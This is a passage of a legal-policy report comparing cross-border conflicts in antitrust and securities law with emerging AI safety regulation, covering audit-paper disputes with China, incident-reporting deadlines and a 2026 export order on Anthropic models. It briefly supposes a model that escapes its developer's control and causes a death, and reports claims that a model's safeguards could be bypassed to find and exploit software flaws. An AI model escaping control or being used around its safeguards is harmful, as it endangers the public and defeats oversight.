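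These causes are hard to separate because all three grew stronger in the 1990s. Trade was also expanding, and former communist countries were writing competition laws in the hope of joining the EU. American courts later removed one source of conflict by limiting foreign buyers' claims for treble damages. But the uranium and Laker cases count against the other two explanations more than against shared aims, because governments fought over those cases even though they already had regular dealings and the companies already faced enormous bills.

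### Industrial policy since 2024

If shared aims produced the cooperation, it should weaken when governments want competition law to serve other purposes. China provides the clearest evidence, because its market regulator appears to consider trade disputes as well as competition. It opened an investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, a week after new American chip export controls, and one of Google in February 2025, as new American tariffs took effect. In July 2025 it approved the merger of two American makers of engineering software, Synopsys and Ansys, less than two weeks after the United States lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. The White House announced in November 2025 that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

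Western governments have not gone as far. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi urged the Commission to give more weight to innovation and security when it reviews mergers, and the Commission began revising its guidelines in 2025. In January 2025 the British government replaced the chairman of its competition authority because it wanted more emphasis on growth. It later asked the authority to consider whether other countries' agencies were already dealing with a worldwide problem. That request reduces friction but makes Britain somewhat less independent.

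The dispute over Google shows that governments can clash over a case even when their antitrust enforcers agree. In April 2025 the Justice Department won a ruling from an American court that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. Yet President Trump threatened to retaliate when the European Commission fined Google over the same business that September. The two enforcers had reached similar conclusions, whereas in the uranium dispute the governments had disagreed about whether the conduct was wrong. The agencies still cooperate on cases, but they cannot count on their governments to accept the results.

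### Which of these causes exist for AI

AI regulators' aims only partly overlap. They all want to keep models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the United States and China did not join the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. Judging by the history of antitrust, regulators are most likely to cooperate on a short list of catastrophic dangers, and much less likely to cooperate on content or market power.

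Technical staff in the network of AI institutes have begun to work together repeatedly. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, with the companies' consent, which worked much like a merger waiver. The EU's AI Office, unlike most of the institutes, can enforce its rules, but no published agreement requires it to notify the US government before it opens a case against an American developer. Competition agencies had worked on many cases together before they disagreed over the GE-Honeywell merger, whereas AI regulators may face their first serious dispute with almost no such experience.

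Developers bear the cost of separate reviews, but they have less reason than merging companies to help regulators share evidence. A merger usually cannot close until the agencies approve it, whereas a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. The American framework for early access could give developers more reason to help. If the US government is already testing a model before release, its developer might prefer to let European officials see the results rather than repeat the work. National security could prevent that, since a government may classify what it learns about a model's ability to design weapons.

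AI regulation has no counterpart to antitrust leniency either. Cartel members race to confess because another member might confess first, but a developer that hides a dangerous test result usually has no partner who could report it. AI regulators have an advantage over the antitrust officials of the 1970s because officials, rather than private plaintiffs, enforce the main frontier duties. A company in Westinghouse's position could not use those duties to start an international dispute that its own government would rather avoid.

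## How securities law reached foreign companies and auditors

Antitrust disputes eased as governments came to agree about cartels, but securities law took a different course. American judges extended it abroad from 1968 and cut it back sharply in 2010, but American regulators still controlled who could sell shares in the United States. After legal proceedings failed to settle a long dispute with China over audit records, regulators used that control to end it.

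### The conduct and effects tests

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids fraud in buying or selling securities, but Congress did not say whether it covers deals made abroad. The Second Circuit worked out an answer in three cases.

In *Schoenbaum v. Firstbrook* (1968), a shareholder of Banff Oil, a Canadian company listed in New York and Toronto, complained that the company had sold shares too cheaply to its controlling shareholder, which knew of an unannounced oil discovery. The sale took place in Canada, but the court applied American law under what became the effects test, because the sale could harm Americans who had bought the stock in New York.

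The conduct test came from *Leasco v. Maxwell* (1972). Leasco, an American computer-leasing company, said the British publisher Robert Maxwell had misled it into buying shares in his company, Pergamon Press, on the London Stock Exchange. The court held that US securities law could apply even though the purchases took place in Britain, because Leasco said it had heard some of the lies in the United States.

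*Bersch v. Drexel Firestone* (1975) concerned IOS, a mutual-fund group run from Geneva that had sold shares to thousands of investors, most of them foreign. Judge Henry Friendly held that Americans living in the United States could sue wherever the fraud took place. Americans living abroad could sue if important acts in the United States had contributed significantly to their losses, and foreigners who bought abroad could sue only if such acts had directly caused their losses. Friendly admitted that if the court were asked for statutory language that compelled these rules, "we would be unable to respond".

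### *Morrison* and the transaction test

The Supreme Court discarded both tests in *Morrison et al. v. National Australia Bank Ltd. et al* (2010). According to the opinion, National Australia Bank had bought HomeSide, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments, in 1998. HomeSide's value depended on how long borrowers would keep paying, and its managers allegedly made early repayment look unrealistically rare. The bank wrote down HomeSide's assets by $450 million in July 2001 and by another $1.75 billion that September, and the bank's shares fell. The remaining plaintiffs were Australians who had bought their shares outside the United States.

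The investors lost 8–0, SCOTUSblog's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* records, with Justice Scalia writing the main opinion. He reasoned in four steps:

1. The lower courts had treated the question as one of jurisdiction. Scalia held that they had the power to hear the case, and that the real question was whether section 10(b) prohibited what the bank had done.
2. Nothing in section 10(b) clearly applied abroad, so the presumption against extraterritoriality confined it to the United States.
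3. The investors replied that they wanted to apply the law at home, because the deception had happened in Florida. Scalia answered that most foreign disputes involve some American activity, so the presumption would be worthless if any such activity could defeat it.
4. He therefore looked for the statute's "focus" and found it in purchases and sales of securities. Section 10(b) covers securities listed on American exchanges and other securities bought or sold in the United States.

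Scalia also relied on the risk of conflict with foreign law. Australia, Britain and France had objected to the lawsuit, and countries differ over what a company must disclose, what damages investors can recover and whether they can sue as a class. Truth on the Market's *F Cubed and jurisdictional competition* (2010) quotes his concern about "incompatibility with the applicable laws of other countries". In *Hartford*, seventeen years earlier, he had wanted judges to weigh foreign interests case by case, which they don't have to do under the transaction test. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, would have kept the old tests and dismissed the case because it was mainly Australian.

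The test can treat shareholders in the same company very differently. After a corruption scandal at the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, investors who had bought its securities in New York obtained a $2.95 billion settlement that excluded people who had bought its shares in São Paulo.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether US securities law covers a foreign company that was not a party to the American transaction. In 2014 the Second Circuit dismissed claims by hedge funds that had bet against Volkswagen through private contracts and accused Porsche of lying about its plans to take Volkswagen over. The court held that even if the contracts were American, the claims were "predominantly foreign" because Porsche was not a party to them. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in 2018, in a case about American certificates that represented Toshiba shares and that banks had created,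 apparently without Toshiba's involvement. It held that section 10(b) could apply to purchases of those certificates in the United States, but that the buyers also had to connect Toshiba's alleged fraud to their purchases.

A developer that openly publishes a model is in a similar position to Toshiba if another company sells the model in America. Congress has not passed a frontier safety statute, but if it passed one without stating its geographic reach, judges would have to determine its focus. The statute would cover a model trained in Hangzhou and sold in Chicago if its focus were sale, but not if its focus were training.

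### The Dodd-Frank clause

Congress responded to *Morrison* within four weeks. Section 929P(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law signed on 21 July 2010, covers fraud cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Justice Department. According to Mondaq's *Extraterritoriality Decision*, it gives courts jurisdiction if significant steps towards the fraud took place in the United States, or if conduct abroad had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. Lawsuits by private investors remained subject to *Morrison*.

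Read literally, the clause achieved nothing. Congress gave the courts "jurisdiction", but Scalia had just held that they already had it and that the limit lay in section 10(b) itself, which Congress left unchanged. Proskauer's *First Appellate Decision Holds That SEC Can Bring Extraterritorial Enforcement Action* recounts how a federal trial judge in Utah explained the mistake in 2017. The judge said that Congress had written the first versions before *Morrison*, when courts still used the language of jurisdiction, and compared a late correction to making "a steaming battleship" turn on a dime.

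That case, *SEC v. Scoville*, concerned Traffic Monsoon, a Utah company that sold internet advertising packages. The SEC called it a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier customers with later customers' money. About 90% of the buyers lived abroad. The Tenth Circuit ruled for the SEC in January 2019. Judge Ebel held that Congress had plainly meant to extend the fraud rules themselves abroad, regardless of where in the statute it had placed the words.

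Davis Wright Tremaine's *Tenth Circuit Extends SEC's Geographic Reach. Just How Far Is Uncertain* (2019) describes the ruling's limits. Only two of the three judges joined that reasoning, and they relied on what Traffic Monsoon had done in Utah. They did not decide whether effects in the United States would allow the SEC to pursue a fraud committed entirely abroad.

The table applies the three sets of rules to a Sydney company that publishes false accounts and has shares listed in both Sydney and New York.

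| Buyer | Private suit under *Bersch* | Private suit since *Morrison* | Government case under Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American who buys in New York | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An American at home who buys in Sydney | Yes | No | If significant steps took place in America, or the effect there was foreseeable and substantial |
| An Australian who buys in Sydney, after staff in New York falsified the accounts | Yes, if their acts directly caused the loss | No | Yes, if their acts were significant steps in the fraud |
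| An Australian who buys in Sydney, after a fraud carried out entirely in Australia | No | No | Only if there was a foreseeable and substantial effect in America |

Congress thus restored the law's wide reach for officials but left private plaintiffs with the narrower one. Antitrust courts had arrived at the same division less deliberately. Congress overrode much of the judges' restraint in less than a month, so a foreign company cannot treat a narrow reading of a statute as permanent.

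### Share prices after *Morrison*

*Morrison* gave economists an unusual chance to test the "bonding hypothesis", the idea that foreign companies list in the United States partly to reassure investors by binding themselves to strict law. *The Economic Consequences of the U.S. Supreme Court’s Morrison v. National Australia*, by Gagnon and Karolyi, compared the American and home-market share prices of 1,000 foreign companies from 42 countries. News about a company's business should affect both prices and so largely cancel out in the comparison. On the day of the ruling, the American price rose by 0.37% relative to the home price.

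Gagnon and Karolyi (2018), in *An Unexpected Test of the Bonding Hypothesis*, conclude that investors value American legal protection. The ruling had removed that protection from shares bought on the companies' home exchanges but not from those bought in New York. But comparing the two prices cannot show whether the companies as a whole became more or less valuable. One day's prices are also noisy, since Asian markets had already closed when the Court ruled.

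Licht, Poliquin and colleagues (2018) reached a different conclusion in *What makes the bonding stick*. They used matched samples, among other methods, to measure changes in the share values of US-listed foreign companies. They chose 29 March 2010, the day of the oral argument, as their event date because the justices signalled then that they intended to narrow the law. Share values rose or showed no significant change, whereas they should have fallen if strict American liability made these companies more valuable. The companies' disclosure quality also remained stable afterwards.

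Both results could be right, because an investor may pay slightly more for a share that carries the right to sue even if shareholders as a group gain little from lawsuits whose settlements their own company funds. The conflicting findings about companies' behaviour are harder to reconcile. *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* found that foreign companies volunteered less information after the ruling, although they may have maintained the quality of their mandatory disclosures.

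*Morrison* also changed less than many people expected. *The Myth of Morrison* (Bartlett, Cain and colleagues, 2018) examines 388 securities fraud suits filed against foreign companies between 2002 and 2017 and rejects the description of the ruling as a "steamroller". Before 2010, investors had mostly sued companies with American listings, and they could still do so afterwards.

### Audit papers that could not leave China

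An auditor's working papers record what the auditor checked and why it believed the company's accounts. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required foreign firms that audit US-listed companies to give these papers on request to the SEC or the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator the Act created. Chinese secrecy and archives rules forbade accounting firms to send these papers abroad without official permission.

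One fraud investigation involved a Chinese seafood company listed in New York that had paid $27 million for a business whose main asset was know-how for an algae-based drink. The seller had acquired that know-how five months earlier for $8,600, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* (2014). The SEC wanted the audit papers to see how the auditor, Dahua, had checked the value. Dahua replied that it would like to help but that China's finance ministry had told it not to.

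The SEC made similar requests about nine other companies between March 2011 and April 2012. In October 2011 Chinese officials called in six accounting firms and told them that they could not give papers directly to foreign regulators, who should approach the Chinese authorities instead. The officials said the government would punish any firm that handed papers over directly without permission.

This was a true conflict, since an auditor that had received a valid American request and could not get Chinese permission had to break one country's law or leave the market. Dahua left, while the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC stayed. In January 2014 Cameron Elliot, an SEC administrative law judge, barred the four from practising before the SEC for six months and censured Dahua. HSF Kramer's *Big Four settle disclosure case with SEC* (2015) notes that he refused to treat Chinese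 law as an excuse. He also sealed much of his discussion of Chinese law and the two regulators' dealings because he feared that his candour would harm their talks.

Berman Tabacco's *SEC v. Chinese Auditors Update* reports that Chinese shares fell sharply after the decision and that Chinese regulators accused the judge of disregarding their progress. But the bar never took effect, because the four firms appealed and then settled in February 2015.

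Under the SEC's *Corrected Order on the Basis of Offers of Settlement of Certain Respondents* (2015), each firm paid $500,000 and the SEC suspended the case for four years. Future audit papers would go through China's securities regulator. A firm that could not attest that it had produced its papers as promised would face an automatic six-month partial bar. Deloitte's affiliate also admitted in the order that it had known of the possible conflict when it registered with the PCAOB in 2004.

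The settlement covered only SEC requests in particular fraud investigations. The PCAOB also wanted to inspect the firms routinely, choosing for itself which audits to review whether or not anyone suspected fraud, and China still refused.

### The delisting law and the 2022 agreement

In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin disclosed that employees had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, signed that December. The Act required the SEC to ban trading in a US-listed company's shares if, for three consecutive years, a foreign government kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor. Congress cut the period to two years in December 2022.

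The SEC had long been able to bar Chinese auditors, but it had settled instead of using that power fully. The new Act gave officials no such choice once the PCAOB made the required findings. The PCAOB made its first finding against China in December 2021, and the SEC then identified more than 170 companies as exposed, according to the National Law Review.

China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on 26 August 2022. Under it, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete audit papers and question anyone involved. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes how it tested these terms. More than thirty staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm, including some that China had earlier considered too sensitive. They received every document they asked for, and in December the PCAOB withdrew its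 finding, which stopped the countdown to a US trading ban. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

The PCAOB credits the delisting law for this access. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim, since more than a decade of negotiation had not produced the access. China could also agree without repealing its secrecy rules, because they had always let officials grant permission.

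However, the threat also gave companies a reason to leave American exchanges. Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) notes that five state-owned companies had moved to leave shortly before the agreement. They included the oil producers PetroChina and Sinopec, whose audit papers China had good reason to guard. China therefore opened its auditors' files after some of its most sensitive companies had arranged to leave. Other companies could reduce their dependence on New York by listing in Hong Kong.

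The agreement has lasted four years. In *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech from September 2025, the PCAOB's acting chairman said inspectors had found critical problems at every firm they examined in China and Hong Kong. About seventy mainland companies had listed in the United States that year, most with auditors based outside China, and the PCAOB planned to look closely at that pattern. A company whose auditor has no office in China faces less risk under the delisting law if the agreement collapses.

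In February 2026 the SEC's chairman said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). That October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). It was the first visit to China by the head of the PCAOB. After years of refusal, Beijing now lets American inspectors work in mainland China, but they can stay only as long as Chinese officials permit it.

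### Accepting another country's rules

Regulators also reduced conflict by accepting foreign rules, standards or help. Since 1991, large Canadian companies have been able to sell securities in the United States using documents prepared under Canadian rules. The SEC usually does not review these documents, but American fraud law still applies to the statements in them. Canada offers American companies similar treatment. The SEC had considered including Britain but began with Canada because its disclosure rules were closest to American ones.

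Accounting needed a common standard because national rules could differ enough to turn a profit into a loss. Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks for 1993 under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion under American ones. In 2007 the SEC stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts with American rules if they used International Financial Reporting Standards exactly as the international board issued them. The EU had required its thousands of listed companies to use those standards since 2005. The SEC did not adopt them for American companies.

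Regulators request evidence from foreign counterparts for investigations under a memorandum that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) drew up in 2002. Before joining, a regulator must show that it can legally obtain bank and brokerage records and share them with foreign regulators, and several countries changed their laws to qualify. Requests grew from 56 in 2003 to more than 3,000 a year by 2015. A member may refuse a request that would violate its own law or its essential national interest, which limits the memorandum's use in the hardest cases. But the memorandum gave China's regulator a way to help the SEC without letting auditors deal with it directly. The Hong Kong law firm Charltons reports that the SEC began to receive the disputed audit papers through this channel in 2013, after Elliot's hearing had begun.

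### How a regulator decides that foreign rules are comparable

Substituted compliance, in which a regulator accepts compliance with comparable foreign rules in place of its own, became important for derivatives after the 2008 financial crisis. The United States and the EU both wrote new rules for swaps, such as contracts in which one bank pays another a fixed interest rate in exchange for a variable one. A swap between a bank in New York and one in Paris could fall under both sets of rules.

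Some of the duties threatened to contradict each other. Each side wanted banks to put standard swaps through a clearing house it had approved. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them defaults. Because banks can clear a swap only once, some trades could not satisfy both regulators unless one accepted the other's clearing houses.

Suppose a French bank has registered as a swap dealer with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, and wants to follow French and EU rules instead. Under guidance that the CFTC issued in 2013, the process worked roughly as follows:

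1. The bank, its trade association or its regulator sends the CFTC a list that matches each American duty with a rule at home.
2. The CFTC compares what the two rules are for and what they achieve. A rule can be comparable without being identical.
3. It examines whether the home regulator supervises dealers thoroughly and has the power to punish them.
4. It arranges to receive information from the home regulator and keeps its own right to see the bank's records.
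5. It decides duty by duty. The bank follows home rules where the CFTC has accepted them and American rules everywhere else.

In December 2013 the CFTC accepted many company-wide rules, such as those on risk management, from Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland in place of its own. For rules on individual trades, it accepted only some from the EU and Japan. An agreement on clearing houses took until 2016, partly because the CFTC and the EU disagreed about how much collateral traders should post. European banks would have faced much higher capital charges for using American clearing houses if the EU had not recognised them, so the EU too could bargain by threatening exclusion.

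AI regulators could use this procedure for mutual recognition. The United States would not pass the second step today because it has no federal AI safety statute. The European Commission might accept incident reports made under California's law if the deadlines matched, but that law has no equivalent of the EU's duty to reduce systemic risks. A country that barred developers from showing their test results to foreign officials would fail the fourth step, as China would have before 2022 because of its audit rules.

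### Why exclusion may work less well for AI

Judges and officials had said for years that Chinese auditors must obey American law, but China gave full access to audit records only when its companies stood to lose their American listings. A government with a large market could similarly threaten to exclude an AI developer. The delisting law suggests that the government should write the penalty into a statute with a fixed deadline, since officials who can postpone a penalty may settle for less.

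Withholding a listing is unusually effective, though, because a company cannot trade its shares on the New York Stock Exchange without the cooperation of the exchange and the SEC. A developer needs no listing for people abroad to use its model. If it has published the weights, companies in the excluding country can download them and run the model on their own computers. Even a model kept on the developer's servers may reach users through resellers or disguised connections. The threat of exclusion therefore works best against developers that depend on large, visible customers, such as banks and hospitals, which will not use a banned product.

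Exclusion also protects people less in AI than in securities. Delisting a fraudulent company from the New York exchange makes it much harder for the company to take money from American investors, so it provides much of the protection the regulator wants even if the company never reforms. A country that excludes an unsafe model is still exposed to attackers who use it from elsewhere, and it loses the leverage it had from the developer's sales there.

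## Whether AI safety duties contradict one another

Under the *Hartford Fire* test, two laws truly conflict if one company cannot comply with both. Chinese auditors faced such a conflict because the United States demanded papers that China forbade them to hand over. The table applies the test to nine pairs of frontier developers' duties. "Same" means one document satisfies both laws.

| Pair of duties | Clauses | Result |
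|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework and transparency reports in California and in New York | SB 53, § 22757.12; RAISE Act, § 1421 | Same |
| Reporting incidents to the EU, California and New York | EU Code, Measure 9.3; SB 53, § 22757.13(c); RAISE Act, § 1422(3) | Cumulative |
| US rules against "ideological bias" in government AI, and EU rules against discrimination | Executive Order 14319; AI Act, Art. 10(2); EU Code, Appendix 1.1 | Cumulative |
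| Chinese content rules, and other countries' rules | Interim Measures, Art. 4 | Cumulative, with separate filters |
| Publishing test results, and keeping them secret for security | SB 53, § 22757.12(f); RAISE Act, § 1421(5); EU Code, Measure 10.2 | Cumulative for American secrets; true conflict possible for other countries' secrets |
| Giving the EU a model report, and keeping US government tests confidential | EU Code, Measures 7.4 and 7.7 | Cumulative |
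| Giving the EU an incident report, and protecting US classified information | EU Code, Measure 9.2; US secrecy law | True conflict possible |
| Giving the EU access to a model, and obeying a US export order | AI Act, Art. 92; US Export Administration Regulations, § 744.22(b) | True conflict if such an order is in force and the US refuses a licence |
| Giving the EU documents, and obeying China's data law | AI Act, Art. 91; Data Security Law, Art. 36 | True conflict if China refuses permission |

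California and New York both describe their duties as "cumulative with any other duties", so sending a report to the EU does not excuse a developer from filing one that California requires.

### A reporting schedule that satisfies three laws

The incident rules set different deadlines, which start running at different points. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. The developer then has two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Developers that do not follow the Code have no fixed deadline but must still report "without undue delay" under the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious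 incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from a reasonable belief that one occurred.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that its model has escaped its control, permanently damaged a power station and caused a death. Other people are still in danger. The latest dates for its reports are:

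- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.:** an alert to a suitable authority, such as the police, under both states' 24-hour rule.
- **Wednesday 3 March:** a first report to the EU's AI Office.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.:** a report to New York.
- **Tuesday 16 March:** a report to California.
- **Wednesday 31 March:** a follow-up report to the AI Office, and another at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident.
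- **Sixty days after it resolves the incident:** a final report to the AI Office.

The developer can simplify this by sending the alert on Tuesday and reporting to all three regulators by Wednesday morning, since none of the laws forbids an early report. The three reports could use nearly the same text. The first EU report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Adding the last two items to the EU report would cover what all three regulators ask for.

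A report written in two days may contain mistakes, but the laws allow for that. The Code lets a developer record that it does not yet have some of the information. Both states accept amended reports, and their bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. Over-reporting is also safe in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) encourages developers to report incidents involving models too small for the law to cover.

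### Rules about what a model may say

Contradictions seem more likely in rules about content, because governments disagree about politics more than about deadlines. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as such an ideology.

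European law makes developers look for discrimination. The EU Code lists non-discrimination among the matters signatories must consider when identifying systemic risks. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

Suppose a developer finds that its model ranks identical job applications lower when the applicant has a Turkish name, and corrects this. The correction helps it comply with the European rule, and an American agency could hardly call equal treatment of identical applications ideological. The EU and the United States might disagree about a model that adjusted its rankings so that equal numbers were hired from each group, but the European rules on bias do not generally require that. The American order also covers only what federal agencies buy. A developer could sell them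 a separately configured version, or give up the contract without breaking any law.

China's Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the state. In a February 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee asks providers to show that their model refuses at least 95% of a set of test questions it should not answer. A model with these restrictions would struggle to meet the American neutrality rule, but the restrictions apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can filter answers there without filtering them in the United States.

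This becomes expensive if a developer builds the restrictions into the model during training, because it may then need two models. Even then, the duties would add to each other rather than conflict. The Chinese, Korean and European approaches do have different aims, and Völkerrechtsblog describes them as "altogether distinct paradigms", but a company can satisfy laws with different aims.

### Publishing results and keeping secrets

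California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Some of those results could help an attacker, so both laws let developers redact details that would endanger the public, their own cybersecurity or American national security. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything that another federal or state law forbids them to publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The EU Code asks for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it also permits redactions.

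These exceptions work well for an American company with American secrets, but less well for a foreign one. Suppose France classifies a French developer's finding about how its model could assist a cyberattack. French secrecy law is neither federal nor state law, and a French secret may have nothing to do with American national security. The developer could argue that publication would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, and that argument would often be right. But if France wanted secrecy only for diplomatic reasons, the developer might have to break one of the two laws.

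The confidential report that a signatory sends to the AI Office contains much more than the published summary. It includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a description of the security measures, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months. Samples from a test of nuclear or biological knowledge could contain information that the US government wants to keep secret.

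The Code has exceptions for this problem. Signatories may redact the report only where a national security law that applies to them requires it. They need to share outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a developer can withhold a report that a government institute gave it in confidence. California's SB 53 similarly does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

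The Code's rule on incident reports is narrower. It allows redactions that other EU law requires, but does not mention other countries' national security laws. If a model broke into an American military network and the Pentagon classified the details, an American developer could send the AI Office a complete report only by breaking American law. Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission could accept a partial report as enough under the AI Act, but the developer would depend on its willingness to do so.

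Developers have even less discretion when the Commission makes a formal demand. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it request access to the model, including the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses, and neither article makes an exception for foreign law. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

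A Chinese developer could have the same difficulty as the Chinese auditors. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Lawyers could dispute whether the AI Office is such a body. If it is, a developer in Hangzhou would need Beijing's permission to answer an Article 91 request.

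### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments came closest to giving a frontier developer incompatible orders in June 2026. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export either of its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access to them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it switched both models off for everyone.

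Reuters (2026) saw the letter, which expressed concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that trace the order to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

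In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger, describing the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that withdrawing models over such a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this view. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

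The European Commission said on Sunday that it was assessing the consequences for European users and that such measures should not discriminate against partners (The News International, *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision*, 2026). A spokesman called the episode another example of why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

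The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model's use by American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, according to DW. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear why officials had changed their minds.

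The legal basis was new in several ways. The Commerce Department regularly tells companies by private letter that they need a licence, but usually for chips or chip-making equipment bound for particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never before claimed that a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, was controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

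### What kind of conflict this was

The June order did not create a true conflict between American and European law. The EU AI Act regulates models that developers sell in Europe but does not oblige anyone to sell there. Anthropic could therefore obey both governments by withdrawing the models, which it did. In *Hartford*, too, one country forbade what the other allowed but did not require.

The two laws still reflected seriously conflicting policies. European customers lost a product that their own law permitted because of a decision they had no part in. This would count as a conflict under Justice Scalia's broader definition in *Hartford*, since one law allowed Europeans to use the model and the other did not. Anthropic's ability to comply with both laws did not resolve the Commission's complaint.

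Switching the models off for everyone may also have helped Anthropic avoid a conflict with British equality law, which counts nationality as part of race. If it had kept them on for Americans only, it might have had to treat colleagues or customers in the same London office differently by nationality. Companies have faced this difficulty before under American arms-export rules. In 2003 a Queensland tribunal exempted Boeing's Australian businesses from anti-discrimination law so that they could obey those rules.

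The episode nearly produced a true conflict. The order barred any foreign person, including the AI Office's staff, from accessing the model without a licence, but the Commission's power to compel access under Article 92 did not begin until a month after the controls ended. If the Commerce Department issued the same order today and the Commission demanded access, the developer would have to defy one of them unless it obtained a licence for the European officials. Withdrawing the model from Europe would not clearly help, because the Commission could still investigate what the developer had done while the model was on sale there.

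### How courts treat a company caught between two laws

Courts have faced such cases for decades, mostly in disputes over evidence. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sued the US government to recover assets worth more than $100 million that the government had seized as enemy property during the Second World War. The government said the company was a front for the German chemical group I.G. Farben, and a court ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records. Disclosing them was a crime under Swiss secrecy law, and the Swiss authorities blocked it. The company produced about 190,000 other documents, but the trial judge dismissed its case.

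The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. Justice Harlan wrote that a court should not dismiss a case when a party failed to comply because it was unable to, and not because of bad faith or fault. The trial judge could still assume, however, that the missing records would have hurt the company's case.

*Aérospatiale* (1987) arose from the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa. The injured people sued the two manufacturers, both owned by the French state. The manufacturers refused to hand over some evidence, arguing that the plaintiffs had to use the procedure in the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad, and that a 1980 French blocking statute made any other disclosure a crime.

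The Supreme Court held that the treaty procedure was optional and that the French statute did not take away an American court's power to order production. By five votes to four, it also refused to require judges to try the treaty first. Judges should instead consider how important the evidence is, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether it can be obtained another way, and what each country has at stake. French prosecutions under the statute have been rare, so American judges can more easily discount the company's risk of prosecution.

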